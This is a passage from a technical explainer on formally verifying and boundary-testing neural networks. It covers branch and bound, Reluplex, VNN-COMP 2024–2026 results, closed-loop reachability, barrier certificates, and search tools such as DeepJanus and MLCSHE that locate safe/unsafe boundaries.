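The right-hand side is smallest at s = 0, where it equals −0.6, the true minimum. The linear bounds give the exact minimum here because both terms depend on the same sum and can only lower the margin, so the margin is lowest at one end of the range of s, where the lines touch the curves. In a deep network, the lines leave gaps that add up from layer to layer. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2024, 2025 and 2026, reduces these gaps by adjusting the slopes α with gradient ascent to make the bound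 as tight as possible.

### Splitting into cases

When the bounds are too loose for a proof, a verifier can divide the problem. A ReLU unit has two phases: it is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. In each phase it is an ordinary linear function. Branch and bound uses this as follows:

1. It computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the property holds.
2. If not, it tries out some inputs, for instance the one where the bound is lowest. If the network fails on one of them, that input is a counterexample.
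3. Otherwise it picks a unit that could be in either phase and splits the problem into two cases, one for each phase.
4. It treats each case in the same way and drops those with a positive bound.

Suppose that both inputs of the example network lie between 0.03 and 0.75, so that s lies between 0.06 and 1.5. Interval bounds give a margin of at least 0.6 − 0.5 − 12 × 0.04 = −0.38, which is negative and so does not show whether this box of inputs contains a failure. Splitting on whether the first unit is active gives tighter bounds. If it is active, s is at least 1, the second term is zero and the margin is at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. If it is inactive, only the second term remains and the margin is at least 0.6 − 0.48 = 0.12. Both bounds are positive, so the box contains no failure.

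The two units have four combinations of phases over the whole square, but they cannot both be active, because s would have to be above 1 and below 0.1. The other three combinations correspond to the three bands of the square, so the small failure region, which local search usually missed, is a separate case. But a verifier usually stops at its first counterexample, so it may report a point in the large triangle and never examine the small region's case. Mapping every region requires computing preimages, which a later section explains.

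SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in VNN-COMP 2026, gives an idea of how much splitting contributes. It first searches for counterexamples by following gradients, then tries linear bounds once, without splitting. It proved 54 of 186 aircraft properties, while α,β-CROWN, which builds on the same kind of bounds, proved 139. On a set of malware classifiers, the two produced 120 and 121 proofs.

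Splitting the input box can work better than splitting the phases when a network has only a few inputs. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs for small networks and ReLU units for large ones.

Branch and bound is closely related to two older ways of stating the problem for a general-purpose solver. Mixed-integer programming adds a variable d for each ReLU unit, which must be 0 (inactive) or 1 (active). With y for the unit's output, four linear inequalities then describe the unit exactly:

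y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d, y ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

The constraints force y = z when d = 1 and y = 0 when d = 0. If d may take any value between 0 and 1, they relax to a triangle around the ReLU curve, and the triangle's upper edge is the line from the previous method. Tight limits l and u make the triangle small and the solver fast, so α,β-CROWN computes good linear bounds before it passes a small network to a mixed-integer solver.

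Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines logical reasoning about the phases with a solver for linear constraints. The best-known example for neural networks is Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced in 2017. It extends the simplex algorithm, the standard method for linear programs, and at first treats a unit's input and output as unrelated. When searching for a negative margin on the example network, it might propose x1 = x2 = 0.5 with an input of 0 and an output of 0.7 for the first unit. The margin would be −0.1, but ReLU(0) is 0, not 0.7. Reluplex might then repair the mismatch by raising the unit's input to 0.7. This moves s to 1.7, where the network's actual margin is −0.1. If the same unit keeps needing repairs, Reluplex splits on its phase.

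NeuralSAT, a newer SMT-style tool from George Mason University, also uses the contradictions it finds to rule out later cases. After finding that the two units of the example network can't both be active, it would record this as a rule and skip every later case in which both are.

### Why the problem is hard

A network with 300 ReLU units has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of phases. Many are impossible, and bounds rule out many others at once, but Katz and colleagues proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete. A claimed counterexample is quick to check, because once the phases are known, only a linear program remains. However, a method that was fast for every ReLU network would also provide a fast method for every other NP-complete problem, and no fast method is known for any of them.

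The proof translates logic puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT problem, the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds, where a clause is a condition such as "a or not b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause fails only for a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. The unit ReLU(b − a − c) returns 1 in that case and 0 in all others. With one such unit per clause, an output

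y1 = 1 − (sum of all clause units)

reaches 1 only if every clause holds. The network must also rule out in-between values such as a = 0.5. The expression ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A second output y2 adds up these expressions for all variables. The forbidden set is then y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0, and a counterexample is the same thing as a solution to the puzzle.

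VNN-COMP includes 100 networks of this kind, each with up to 100 variables. Half have a solution and half don't. Four tools solved all 100 in 2026, so NP-completeness doesn't make every case hard in practice. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, solved all 50 solvable puzzles but could not prove any of the other 50 unsolvable. Finding a counterexample is often easier than proving that none exists, because one lucky guess is enough, while a proof has to cover every case.

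### Aircraft advisories, then and now

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had trained 45 small networks to replace a very large lookup table. Each network has 300 ReLU units, five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each advisory. The system gives the advisory with the lowest output.

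One property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The input set X is a box of distances, angles and speeds that fit this description. Four inequalities define the forbidden set, which contains all outputs in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest value.

The ten properties of this study are still used as a benchmark in VNN-COMP, with 186 combinations of property and network. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs did not finish. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination, three tools solved all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds for each of the first 45. Part of the speedup comes from faster hardware and from developers tuning their tools to a familiar benchmark.

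The competition's overall results show how far verification has come with larger networks. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that the tool solved 2,575 of 2,699 a year earlier, or 95%. The main track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24 and took in several difficult ones, so the slight drop doesn't mean that the tool got worse. One easy benchmark, with 1,080 tasks on tiny sentence classifiers, raises both percentages. Without it, they are 91% for 2026 and 92% for 2025.

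The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on individual benchmarks. Solved tasks include both proofs and counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Power grid control | 4,000 to 680,000 | 63 of 69 | 68 of 69 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
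| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 43 of 45 | 36 of 45 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

The organisers draw many of the tasks anew each year, so small differences between years mean little. The clearest improvement is on photographs with 100 classes. For the traffic signs, the tools found only counterexamples and proved no properties in either year.

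A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN solved all of its tasks and only 62% of theirs. Some properties of the large network allow only one pixel to change, and such a small input set leaves most ReLU units in a single phase, however many there are. The transformers, which weigh different parts of an image against one another, also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Their designers had already made them much shallower and narrower than normal so that the tools might be able to verify them. The competition also includes networks from research on certified training, which tries to make networks easier to verify. A new benchmark in 2026 has 60 tasks on such networks, including many on which α,β-CROWN had earlier taken minutes or failed to finish.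 α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60.

### When a verifier is wrong

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. In 2026, the organisers recorded 1,135 wrong answers in the main track. A new tool, Agate, gave 955 of them, and its developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Of the remaining 180, NeuralSAT gave 94, the tool nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. The published totals don't separate false proofs from missing or invalid counterexamples, so it is unclear how many of the 180 were false proofs.

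There may also be false proofs that nobody noticed. Since the right answer is usually unknown, the organisers can reject a proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. In 2026, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer tasks, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. ACT may handle this type of network better, but the competition had little chance of exposing false proofs here, because the benchmark's designers had removed most images with a known counterexample. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier error on the same benchmark. The tool Marabou passed the tasks to a commercial solver, which could return "infeasible" even where counterexamples were to be expected. A rival team discovered the error.

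To test for this, the α,β-CROWN team contributed a benchmark with counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. In 2026, NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on this benchmark, and α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer there.

The count of wrong answers for 2025 depends on how the organisers treat rounding errors. It was 62 if a counterexample had to violate the property exactly and 495 with a tolerance of one millionth. SobolBox gave most of the 495, including 403 on the sentence classifiers. It samples inputs, refines the most extreme outputs by local search and answers "safe" if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these "safe" verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

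The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, had no recorded wrong answers in the main track and solved 3,108 tasks. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. A clean record in one competition can't establish that a verifier is sound, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Ladner and colleagues therefore say that a long-term goal is for every "safe" answer to come with a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

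### When the network steers a system

A proof about ACAS Xu concerns the advisory at a single moment. It doesn't show that two aircraft will stay apart, because that also depends on how they move and on all later advisories. The example network avoids this problem only because it combines the car, the simulator and the margin in one formula. For a real system, the verifier has to analyse a closed loop, in which the controller's output changes the state and the new state becomes the controller's next input.

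Reachability analysis does this with sets of states:

1. It starts with the set of all possible initial states.
2. It bounds the network's outputs over this set.
3. It applies the equations of motion to the states and outputs, and encloses all possible next states in a new set.
4. It checks whether the new set touches any unsafe state, and returns to step 2.

If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to the last time step analysed. Each set must contain every state the system can reach, but it usually contains others too, and this excess is called over-approximation.

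A simple case shows how the excess can grow. Let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane in metres, positive to the right and negative to the left. At each step, a small network steers the car back by half that distance:

u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x), next x = x + u

The distance therefore halves at every step. Suppose the car starts within 1 metre of the centre and leaves its lane at 2 metres. Interval bounds put x between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.5, so the next x lies between −1.5 and 1.5. These bounds include the case where the car is 1 metre to the right of the centre and steers further right, which the network never does. This error repeats at every step.

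A zonotope avoids most of the error. It represents each quantity as a sum of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1, which preserves the fact that the car steers left when on the right. It still needs a new unknown for each ReLU unit that could be in either phase.

| Step | True greatest distance from the centre | Interval bound | Zonotope bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| 1 | 0.5 m | 1.5 m | 0.75 m |
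| 2 | 0.25 m | 2.25 m | 0.56 m |
| 5 | 0.03 m | 7.6 m | 0.24 m |

After two steps the interval bound crosses the edge of the lane, although the car is never more than 1 metre from the centre. The correct verdict is "unknown", because the bound includes states the car cannot reach, and the unsafe states may all be among them. An engineer who treats the crossing as a failure would label safe behaviour unsafe, and a monitor built on these bounds would brake unnecessarily. Splitting the initial set into smaller pieces tightens the bound, but with ten pieces per state variable, six variables require a million analyses.

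Verisig, a method that Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues published in 2019, verifies the loop for networks that use smooth, S-shaped functions instead of ReLU. These functions are solutions of simple differential equations, so Verisig can rewrite the network as a system of such equations and pass it, together with the equations of motion, to an existing reachability tool. One of its test cases was the MountainCar controller, in which Sinha and colleagues later found rare failures under conditions that the proof did not cover.

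NNV uses star sets, which describe a set of states by linear inequalities on shared variables. It can compute the exact output set of a ReLU network by splitting into cases according to whether each ReLU is active or inactive, or compute a looser enclosure in less time. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes, the latter of which can enclose non-convex sets more tightly.

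When a network is analysed on its own, verification tools can handle more than feed-forward networks, which have no memory. Kaulen and colleagues list recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, and networks defined by differential equations among those that NNV supports. Ladner and colleagues add graph networks and video classifiers. A recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps can also be written out as one long feed-forward network, although its bounds loosen with every step. The 2023 claim by Sharifi and colleagues that reachability analysis can handle only feed-forward controllers is therefore too narrow for networks analysed on their own. Whether the tools can handle recurrent controllers in a closed loop is less clear. CORA and NNV both analyse closed loops, but VNN-COMP has no closed-loop reachability category, so its results don't show whether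 the claim holds there.

One VNN-COMP benchmark simplifies a neural network controller for closed-loop analysis. The controller uses camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. Several linear models approximate the network, each valid in part of the state space, and the tools must prove that the network stays within a fixed error of each model. A reachability analysis can then use the linear models plus the error instead of the network. Nine tools solved all 60 tasks in 2026.

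### Barrier certificates

Reachability analysis covers a limited number of steps. A barrier certificate can prove safety for all time. It is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state,
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state,
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(next x) ≤ 0.

The system starts where B is at most zero, and no step can take it out of that set, so it never becomes unsafe. In the lane example, B(x) = |x| − 1 works because it is at most zero at the start and positive beyond 2 metres, and a car within 1 metre of the centre is within half a metre after the next step. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), B is a ReLU network. An ordinary network verifier can therefore check the third condition once the controller, the equations of motion and B are joined into one network. Interval bounds fail here too, because they allow a next distance of 1.5 metres. The zonotope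 bound of 0.75 metres is below the 1-metre limit, so it proves the condition, and later steps need no separate analysis.

Finding B is the hard part. Researchers often train it as a network and then verify it. VNN-COMP has a benchmark of such certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. The proofs are harder because they must cover the entire bounded state space rather than a small neighbourhood. In 2026, three tools solved all 12 tasks, showing that six certificates were valid and six were not. An invalid certificate doesn't show that the controller is unsafe, because another function might be a valid certificate.

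A related benchmark for a drone controller uses Lyapunov functions, which show that a system settles into a target state. To keep the whole problem in ReLU form, its designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small trained network. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 tasks, 68 of them by proof, and no other tool proved any. The proofs hold for the trained approximation, and applying them to the drone's actual equations would require a bound on the approximation error.

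### Why perception is hard to specify

For ACAS Xu, "straight ahead and approaching" can be written as limits on five numeric inputs. A camera-based detector should find every pedestrian, but nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. A precise formula for that set would be a perfect detector. Researchers therefore verify narrower properties.

The most common property is local robustness. X contains every image in which no pixel value differs by more than ε from a given photograph, and the forbidden set contains all outputs in which a wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. If the photograph shows a pedestrian, a proof covers only the images in X, not the same pedestrian seen from another angle or in the rain. A new photograph needs its own proof, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly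 and for which it is proven robust.

Certified accuracy is still low, even for networks trained to be easy to verify. On small photographs with ten classes and an ε of 2/255, the best network in the certified training benchmark classified 84% of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could certify only 66%. With an ε of 8/255, the figures for the same type of network were 57% and 35%. Across all six networks, 5% of 60,000 verification tasks were undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

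The property is harder to state for an object detector, which outputs many boxes. In the VNN-COMP benchmark for a simplified YOLO detector, a property holds if the detector still places at least one box on the object with enough confidence. That definition ignores false alarms elsewhere in the image. The images are 52 by 52 pixels, far smaller than those from a car's camera.

Changes in viewpoint can also define the input set. In a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by about 0.01 mm or turns by 0.00025 degrees. The images along this movement form a thin curve, so the designers enclosed it in a box with a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. The box also contains images that no camera could take, and a counterexample among them would be weak evidence that the robot could fail.

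A generator, a second network that turns a few numbers into an image, lets the verifier work with ranges of those numbers instead of ranges of pixel values. In one benchmark, the generator draws a scene from the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the rest of the scene, and another network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats both as one network with five inputs and checks whether the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved 20 of 21 such tasks in 2026. This property comes closest to a requirement that an engineer would recognise, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include a lorry with an unusual load.

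## How is the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour located?

Engineers have to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour to learn how far a system stays safe beyond the inputs on which it has been proved safe. Knowing the boundary helps them set limits of use, such as the heaviest rain in which a car may drive itself. It also helps them compare two components that do the same job, because the better one should begin to fail further from ordinary conditions. A runtime monitor also needs the boundary so that it can hand over to a fallback in time.

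The example network has two boundaries, the lines x1 + x2 = 1.6 and x1 + x2 = 0.05. A tester who knows one passing and one failing input can find a boundary point between them by repeatedly testing the midpoint. Between (0.5, 0.5), which passes, and (1, 1), which fails, the midpoint (0.75, 0.75) passes, so the boundary lies between (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 1). Each run halves the remaining distance, and ten runs reduce it from 0.7 to less than 0.001. This method finds only one point on one boundary, and it requires that the same input always give the same result. Spreading points along every boundary and handling systems that behave randomly are harder.

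### Pairs on either side of the boundary

Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, describe how DeepJanus takes on the first of these tasks. It searches for pairs of similar inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it doesn't. Each candidate is a whole pair, with two fitness functions. The first, which the search maximises, is

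sparseness − k × (distance between the two members)

Sparseness is the distance to the nearest pair already in an archive, and k is a small constant. The search minimises the second objective, which is the product of the two members' margins if that product is positive, and −1 otherwise. The product is positive when both members pass or both fail, and it shrinks as either member approaches the boundary. Any pair that straddles the boundary scores −1. On the example network, the inputs (0.7, 0.7) and (0.72, 0.7) have margins of 0.2 and 0.18, so the pair scores 0.036.

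1. The program takes inputs that the system handles correctly, copies each one and slightly alters the copy.
2. It runs both members of every pair and computes the two fitness values.
3. It archives each straddling pair that is far enough from those already there. If a new pair is too close to an archived one, only the pair with the more similar members stays.
4. It selects pairs with NSGA-II and alters one member of each. It also replaces some of the worst pairs with new ones, preferably made from starting inputs that have not yet led to an archived pair.
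5. It returns to step 2 and finally outputs the archive.

Sparseness could help the search cross the flat band of the example network. Once the archive has pairs along the edge of the large triangle, the most distant point in the square is (0, 0). A pair near that corner has high sparseness, so other pairs don't dominate it even before it straddles a boundary. In a space with many parameters, however, there are many distant regions, and most of them may contain no boundary.

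Riccio and Tonella used DeepJanus to test two versions of a handwritten digit classifier and two of a simulated lane-keeping car. The better classifier was 99.1% accurate and the worse one 84.3%. They trained the worse lane keeper on one winding road and the better one on 30 more roads of various shapes. DeepJanus altered the curves of the digits' strokes and of the roads, rather than single pixels, so that the inputs would stay realistic.

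To find out whether the failures mattered, Riccio and Tonella asked people to read 90 misclassified digits from the boundary of each classifier. People read 69 of the better classifier's digits correctly and 82 of the worse one's, and they were less sure of their answers on the better classifier's digits. Riccio and Tonella checked the roads against an American design guideline that sets a minimum curve radius of 47 feet at 15 miles per hour. Only 1 of the better car's 142 boundary roads met the guideline, compared with 56 of 229 for the worse car. The better car therefore failed almost only on roads that engineers shouldn't build. The result for digits is less reassuring, because people could read three quarters of the images that the better classifier got wrong.

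Components can be compared by a single number, the radius, which is the average distance of the boundary inputs from a simple reference such as a straight road. For digits, the radius was 10.60 for the images misclassified by the better classifier and 10.33 for those misclassified by the worse one, a small but statistically significant difference. For roads, the 3% difference between the failing roads could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but the difference between the passing roads was significant. The difference between the classifiers was clearer in human judgements. When two people compared a digit from each boundary, both found the worse classifier's digit easier to read in 77 of 100 cases, and both found the better classifier's digit easier in only 4.

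### When a region counts as unsafe

Sharifi and colleagues object that DeepJanus tests a component rather than the whole system. This applies to the digit classifier but less to the lane keeper, which drove a simulated car and failed only when the car left its lane. They also object that when failures can occur at random, a stray failure in a region that is nearly always safe forms a straddling pair with any passing input next to it. If 2% of runs in the flat band of the example network failed because a pedestrian stepped out at random, DeepJanus could find such pairs all over the band and would report a boundary where there is none.

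Their method, MLCSHE (ML Component Safety Hazard Envelope), therefore uses the probabilistic definition of unsafe regions from the driving example, with a threshold share of failures, p_th, that a domain expert must choose. An input lies near the boundary if the share of failures around it is close to p_th. If the search has tested n inputs within a fixed distance δ of the input and u of them failed, the method estimates this share as p̂ = u/n.

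With few tests this estimate is uncertain, so the method puts a Wilson confidence interval around it:

(p̂ + γ/2) / (1 + γ) ± z / (1 + γ) × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + γ/(4n) ), with γ = z²/n

The simplest textbook interval for the failure rate is p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the fraction of n tests that failed and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. When no test fails, this interval has zero width, which would wrongly suggest that a few passes prove a region safe. The Wilson interval avoids this problem, and after 13 passes and no failures it runs from 0 to 23%.

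The search minimises the fitness, which is the distance from the threshold p_th to the further end of the interval, divided by the larger of p_th and 1 − p_th to keep it between 0 and 1. Sharifi and colleagues give an example with p_th = 0.05. One input has an interval of 0.1 ± 0.05, so the further end is 0.15 and the fitness is 0.10/0.95 = 0.105. Another has an interval of 0.5 ± 0.1, so the further end is 0.6 and the fitness is 0.55/0.95 = 0.579. The first input therefore counts as closer to the boundary. A low fitness requires both a share of failures near the threshold and enough tests to make the interval narrow.

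The result depends on δ as well as on p_th. On the example network with p_th = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, a tenth of the neighbourhood fails for points near the line x1 + x2 = 1.5. The search would target that line instead of the true boundary at 1.6, and the gap gives a monitor a useful buffer. At (0, 0), the small triangle fills 16% of the neighbourhood, so that corner still counts as unsafe. With δ = 0.2, the triangle fills only 4% of the neighbourhood even at the corner, so this second failure region disappears from the result.

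### A boundary for any detector

Boundary testing usually covers one trained network, so testers have to repeat it after every retraining. MLCSHE instead looks for combinations of a scenario and a detector's output that lead to a violation, regardless of which detector produces that output. In the driving example, the search might find that the car comes too close to the vehicle in front if the detector reports that vehicle two seconds late on a certain road in the rain. A monitor could then watch for this combination with any current or future detector.

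The search therefore makes up the boxes itself, instead of using the output of a real detector, and passes them to the rest of the car's software. Eleven numbers describe each reported object: its type, the times when it appears and disappears, and four coordinates each for its first and last box. The program fills in the boxes between those two along a straight path, because freely chosen boxes jumped around unrealistically in early trials. With two objects and seven scenario parameters, such as the shape of the road, the weather and the number of pedestrians, the input space has 2 × 11 + 7 = 29 dimensions.

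MLCSHE splits this space between two populations, one of scenarios and one of output sequences, and evolves them together:

1. It draws ten random scenarios and ten random output sequences.
2. It forms combinations of the two and simulates those it has not run before. In the first round, it tries every possible combination. Later, it pairs each scenario with a few representative output sequences and each output sequence with a few representative scenarios.
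3. It computes the fitness of every combination simulated so far. A scenario or output sequence gets the best fitness of any combination it has taken part in.
4. It chooses new representatives, at most three per population: the fittest member and others picked at random, provided they differ enough from one another.
5. It creates the next generation of each population by selection, crossover and mutation, and returns to step 2 until it has used up its simulations.
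6. It returns the combinations whose fitness is below a closeness threshold, leaving out any that are too similar to one already chosen.

This kind of boundary has drawbacks. Most of the 29 dimensions describe what the detector might report, and some of those reports may never come from a real detector. Sharifi and colleagues point out that a monitor will never encounter such reports. But they still use up simulations and affect the estimated share of failures, so a neighbourhood with 10% failures doesn't mean that any actual detector would fail in 10% of cases. The boundary also depends on the rest of the car, so a new route planner could move it as much as retraining moves an ordinary boundary.

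In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) tie their results to individual components. They divide the operational design domain into situations and estimate how well a component performs in each, updating the estimates with data from real use. They combine these performance estimates with estimates of how often each situation occurs to get an overall risk for the component. A replacement component would need new performance estimates, but the risk figure describes the component that is installed.

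### The driving experiment

Sharifi and colleagues tested MLCSHE on Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. The requirement was the 1.5-metre gap from the driving example, and p_th was 0.1. They compared MLCSHE with random search and an ordinary genetic algorithm that evolves all 29 parameters in a single population. They ran each method ten times with 1,300 simulations per run, which took more than 1,800 hours of computing in total.

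The table shows the average number of distinct boundary solutions each method found. Two solutions are distinct if they are more than 0.1 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the smallest number of tested inputs that a neighbourhood must contain to meet the closeness threshold, which is derived from the fitness formula, not measured in the experiment.

| Closeness threshold | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE | Tested inputs needed |
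|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 4,300 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | about 470 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 37.2 | 39.6 | about 165 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 66.7 | 166.8 | 35 |
| 0.15 | 5.1 | 82.8 | 247.5 | 13 |
| 0.20 | 19.0 | 94.1 | 315.4 | 10 |

At a threshold of 0.10, MLCSHE found two and a half times as many solutions as the genetic algorithm. Its lead was similar when solutions had to be further apart, with 17.9 against 8.0 at a distance of 0.3. It also kept finding new solutions until the simulations ran out, whereas the genetic algorithm levelled off early. Sharifi and colleagues credit both the split into two populations and the rule that keeps representatives different from one another. The genetic algorithm had no such rule, and they did not test the two features separately on Pylot, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from the split.

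As the last column shows, reaching 0.01 would take more than three times as many tests as each run had, so no method could do it. Reaching 0.03 takes about 470 tests in one neighbourhood, over a third of each run's total, and only the genetic algorithm concentrated its tests that much.

Sharifi and colleagues conclude from random search's low numbers on Pylot that the problem is too hard for it. The fitness formula suggests that the measure may instead favour methods that cluster their tests, whether or not they locate the boundary better, though nobody has tested this inference. Random points in 29 dimensions lie far apart. If all the parameters were numbers spread evenly over their ranges, two random points would differ by a third of the range on average, and each of 1,300 points would have, on average, less than one other within a distance of 0.2. A random point can therefore score poorly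 even if it lies exactly on the boundary, because too few tests surround it. Random testing covered failures well in the valet parking experiment, where the system had only three parameters.

Clustering can also bias the estimates. The Wilson interval assumes that the tests in a neighbourhood are independent random draws from it, but a search chooses where to test. If it has mostly tested the failing side of a neighbourhood, the estimated failure probability is too high, and the interval doesn't reflect this. The loosest thresholds can also accept a "boundary solution" deep inside a safe region, because at 0.15 thirteen passes and no failures are enough. At 0.10, a solution needs at least two failures among its neighbours, which makes the 0.10 row better evidence than the two below it.

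Testers could settle the question by drawing new random neighbours around each method's solutions and counting the failures among them. A typical MLCSHE run has 167 solutions, so running 35 new five-minute simulations for each would take about 20 days on one computer. For random search, testers would also have to decide which points to check, because its own scores are so unreliable.

### Photographs, physics and monitors

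DeepJanus needs a formula for altering its inputs, such as the curves of a digit, and no such formula exists for photographs in general. Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, use a generative image model instead. Their tool, Mimicry, starts from a generated image, say of a car, and looks up which class the classifier considers second most likely, say a truck. It then generates a truck and blends the internal codes of the two images:

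new code = κ × (car code) + (1 − κ) × (truck code)

The first layers of each code mostly control shape, the middle ones texture and the last ones colour. Mimicry searches for separate weights κ for each layer until the classifier gives both classes nearly the same confidence. On five image datasets, from handwritten digits to the large photograph collection ImageNet, Mimicry got closer to the classifier's boundary than DeepJanus and another tool, Sinvad. Human judges also found more of its images valid.

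The boundary between two classes can differ from the boundary between right and wrong answers. Even a perfect classifier should give "car" and "truck" similar scores for a picture that is half car and half truck. A picture on the class boundary reveals a fault only if people still clearly see one of the two, so Weißl and colleagues also had people check the labels. The image generator's settings affect which images the search can reach. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) uses Mimicry to study one such setting, truncation, which keeps the generator close to typical images.

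Driving tests have a similar problem, because some scenarios lead to collisions that no driver could avoid. *ScenePilot* (2026) therefore targets physically solvable scenarios that the tested driving system still fails. These lie between the boundary where the system begins to fail and the boundary where failure becomes unavoidable.

The boundary between states where a collision can still be avoided and states where it can't may be far from any obstacle. A car moving at 20 metres per second towards a wall 10 metres away can't brake in time at 8 metres per second squared, because it needs 25 metres to stop. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) trains neural networks to estimate a function that is positive if a robot can still avoid a collision and negative if it can't. Computing this function exactly takes too long while the robot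 is moving. The networks learn only how much to subtract from the distance to the obstacle, and this amount is never negative. Even a badly wrong network therefore can't classify a position inside a known obstacle as safe, but it can still underestimate the stopping distance. The robot's controller can use the function like a barrier certificate, although a learned function needs its own proof before it guarantees safety.

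When an unsafe region is known only from data, a robot may mistake a safe state for an unsafe one and stop needlessly, or mistake an unsafe state for a safe one and possibly crash. *Learning-based Adaptive Safety-Critical Control With Evolving Unsafe Regions* (2025) accounts for this difference in severity when training a barrier. When the unsafe region changes, the method adds or removes data points without retraining from scratch.

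A monitor can also work without a map of the boundary. In his thesis, *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Sharifi (2024) forecasts the safety margin itself, for example how far a taxiing aircraft will be from the centre line in the next few seconds. He compared several neural networks for this task on a simulated aircraft and a simulated car. The Temporal Fusion Transformer predicted imminent violations most accurately, and its memory use and computing time were acceptable. Such a monitor has to give its warning before failure becomes unavoidable, while the fallback can still work.

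## Can the whole failure region be computed with a guarantee?

A verifier that splits its problem into cases normally stops at the first counterexample. If it continues and records a verdict for every part of the input space, it produces a map of the failure regions in which every verdict is proved. Such a map describes a preimage, which is the set of all inputs that the network maps into a given set of outputs. For the example network, the preimage of the negative margins consists of the two failing triangles.

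Computing a preimage exactly takes too long for all but very small networks, so most tools compute an approximation that can err in only one direction. An inner approximation contains only inputs from the preimage but may leave some out. An outer approximation contains the whole preimage but may include other inputs. If the preimage is the set of failing inputs, this guarantees that every input in the inner approximation fails and every input outside the outer approximation is safe.

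### A grid on the example network

The simplest way to get both approximations is to divide the square into 100 cells of side 0.1 and bound the margin in each cell with interval bounds. If the lower bound is positive, the whole cell passes, and if the upper bound is negative, the whole cell fails. Three cells show the possible results:

- With x1 between 0.7 and 0.8 and x2 between 0.6 and 0.7, s lies between 1.3 and 1.5 and the margin between 0.1 and 0.3. The cell is safe.
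- With both inputs between 0.8 and 0.9, s lies between 1.6 and 1.8 and the margin between −0.2 and 0. The cell fails, apart from one corner point where the margin is exactly 0. Such points have no area, so the calculation ignores them.
- With x1 between 0.7 and 0.8 and x2 between 0.8 and 0.9, the margin lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The cell is undecided.

Over the whole grid, the bounds prove that 89 cells are safe and 6 fail, and leave 5 undecided. The 6 failing cells are an inner approximation of the failure set, and adding the 5 undecided cells gives an outer approximation. The failing area therefore lies between 0.06 and 0.11, and its true value is 0.08125.

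To narrow this bracket, the verifier can cut each undecided cell into four and leave the others alone:

| Side of smallest cells | Cells analysed so far | Undecided cells | Failing area lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 5 | 0.0600 and 0.1100 |
| 0.05 | 120 | 9 | 0.0700 and 0.0925 |
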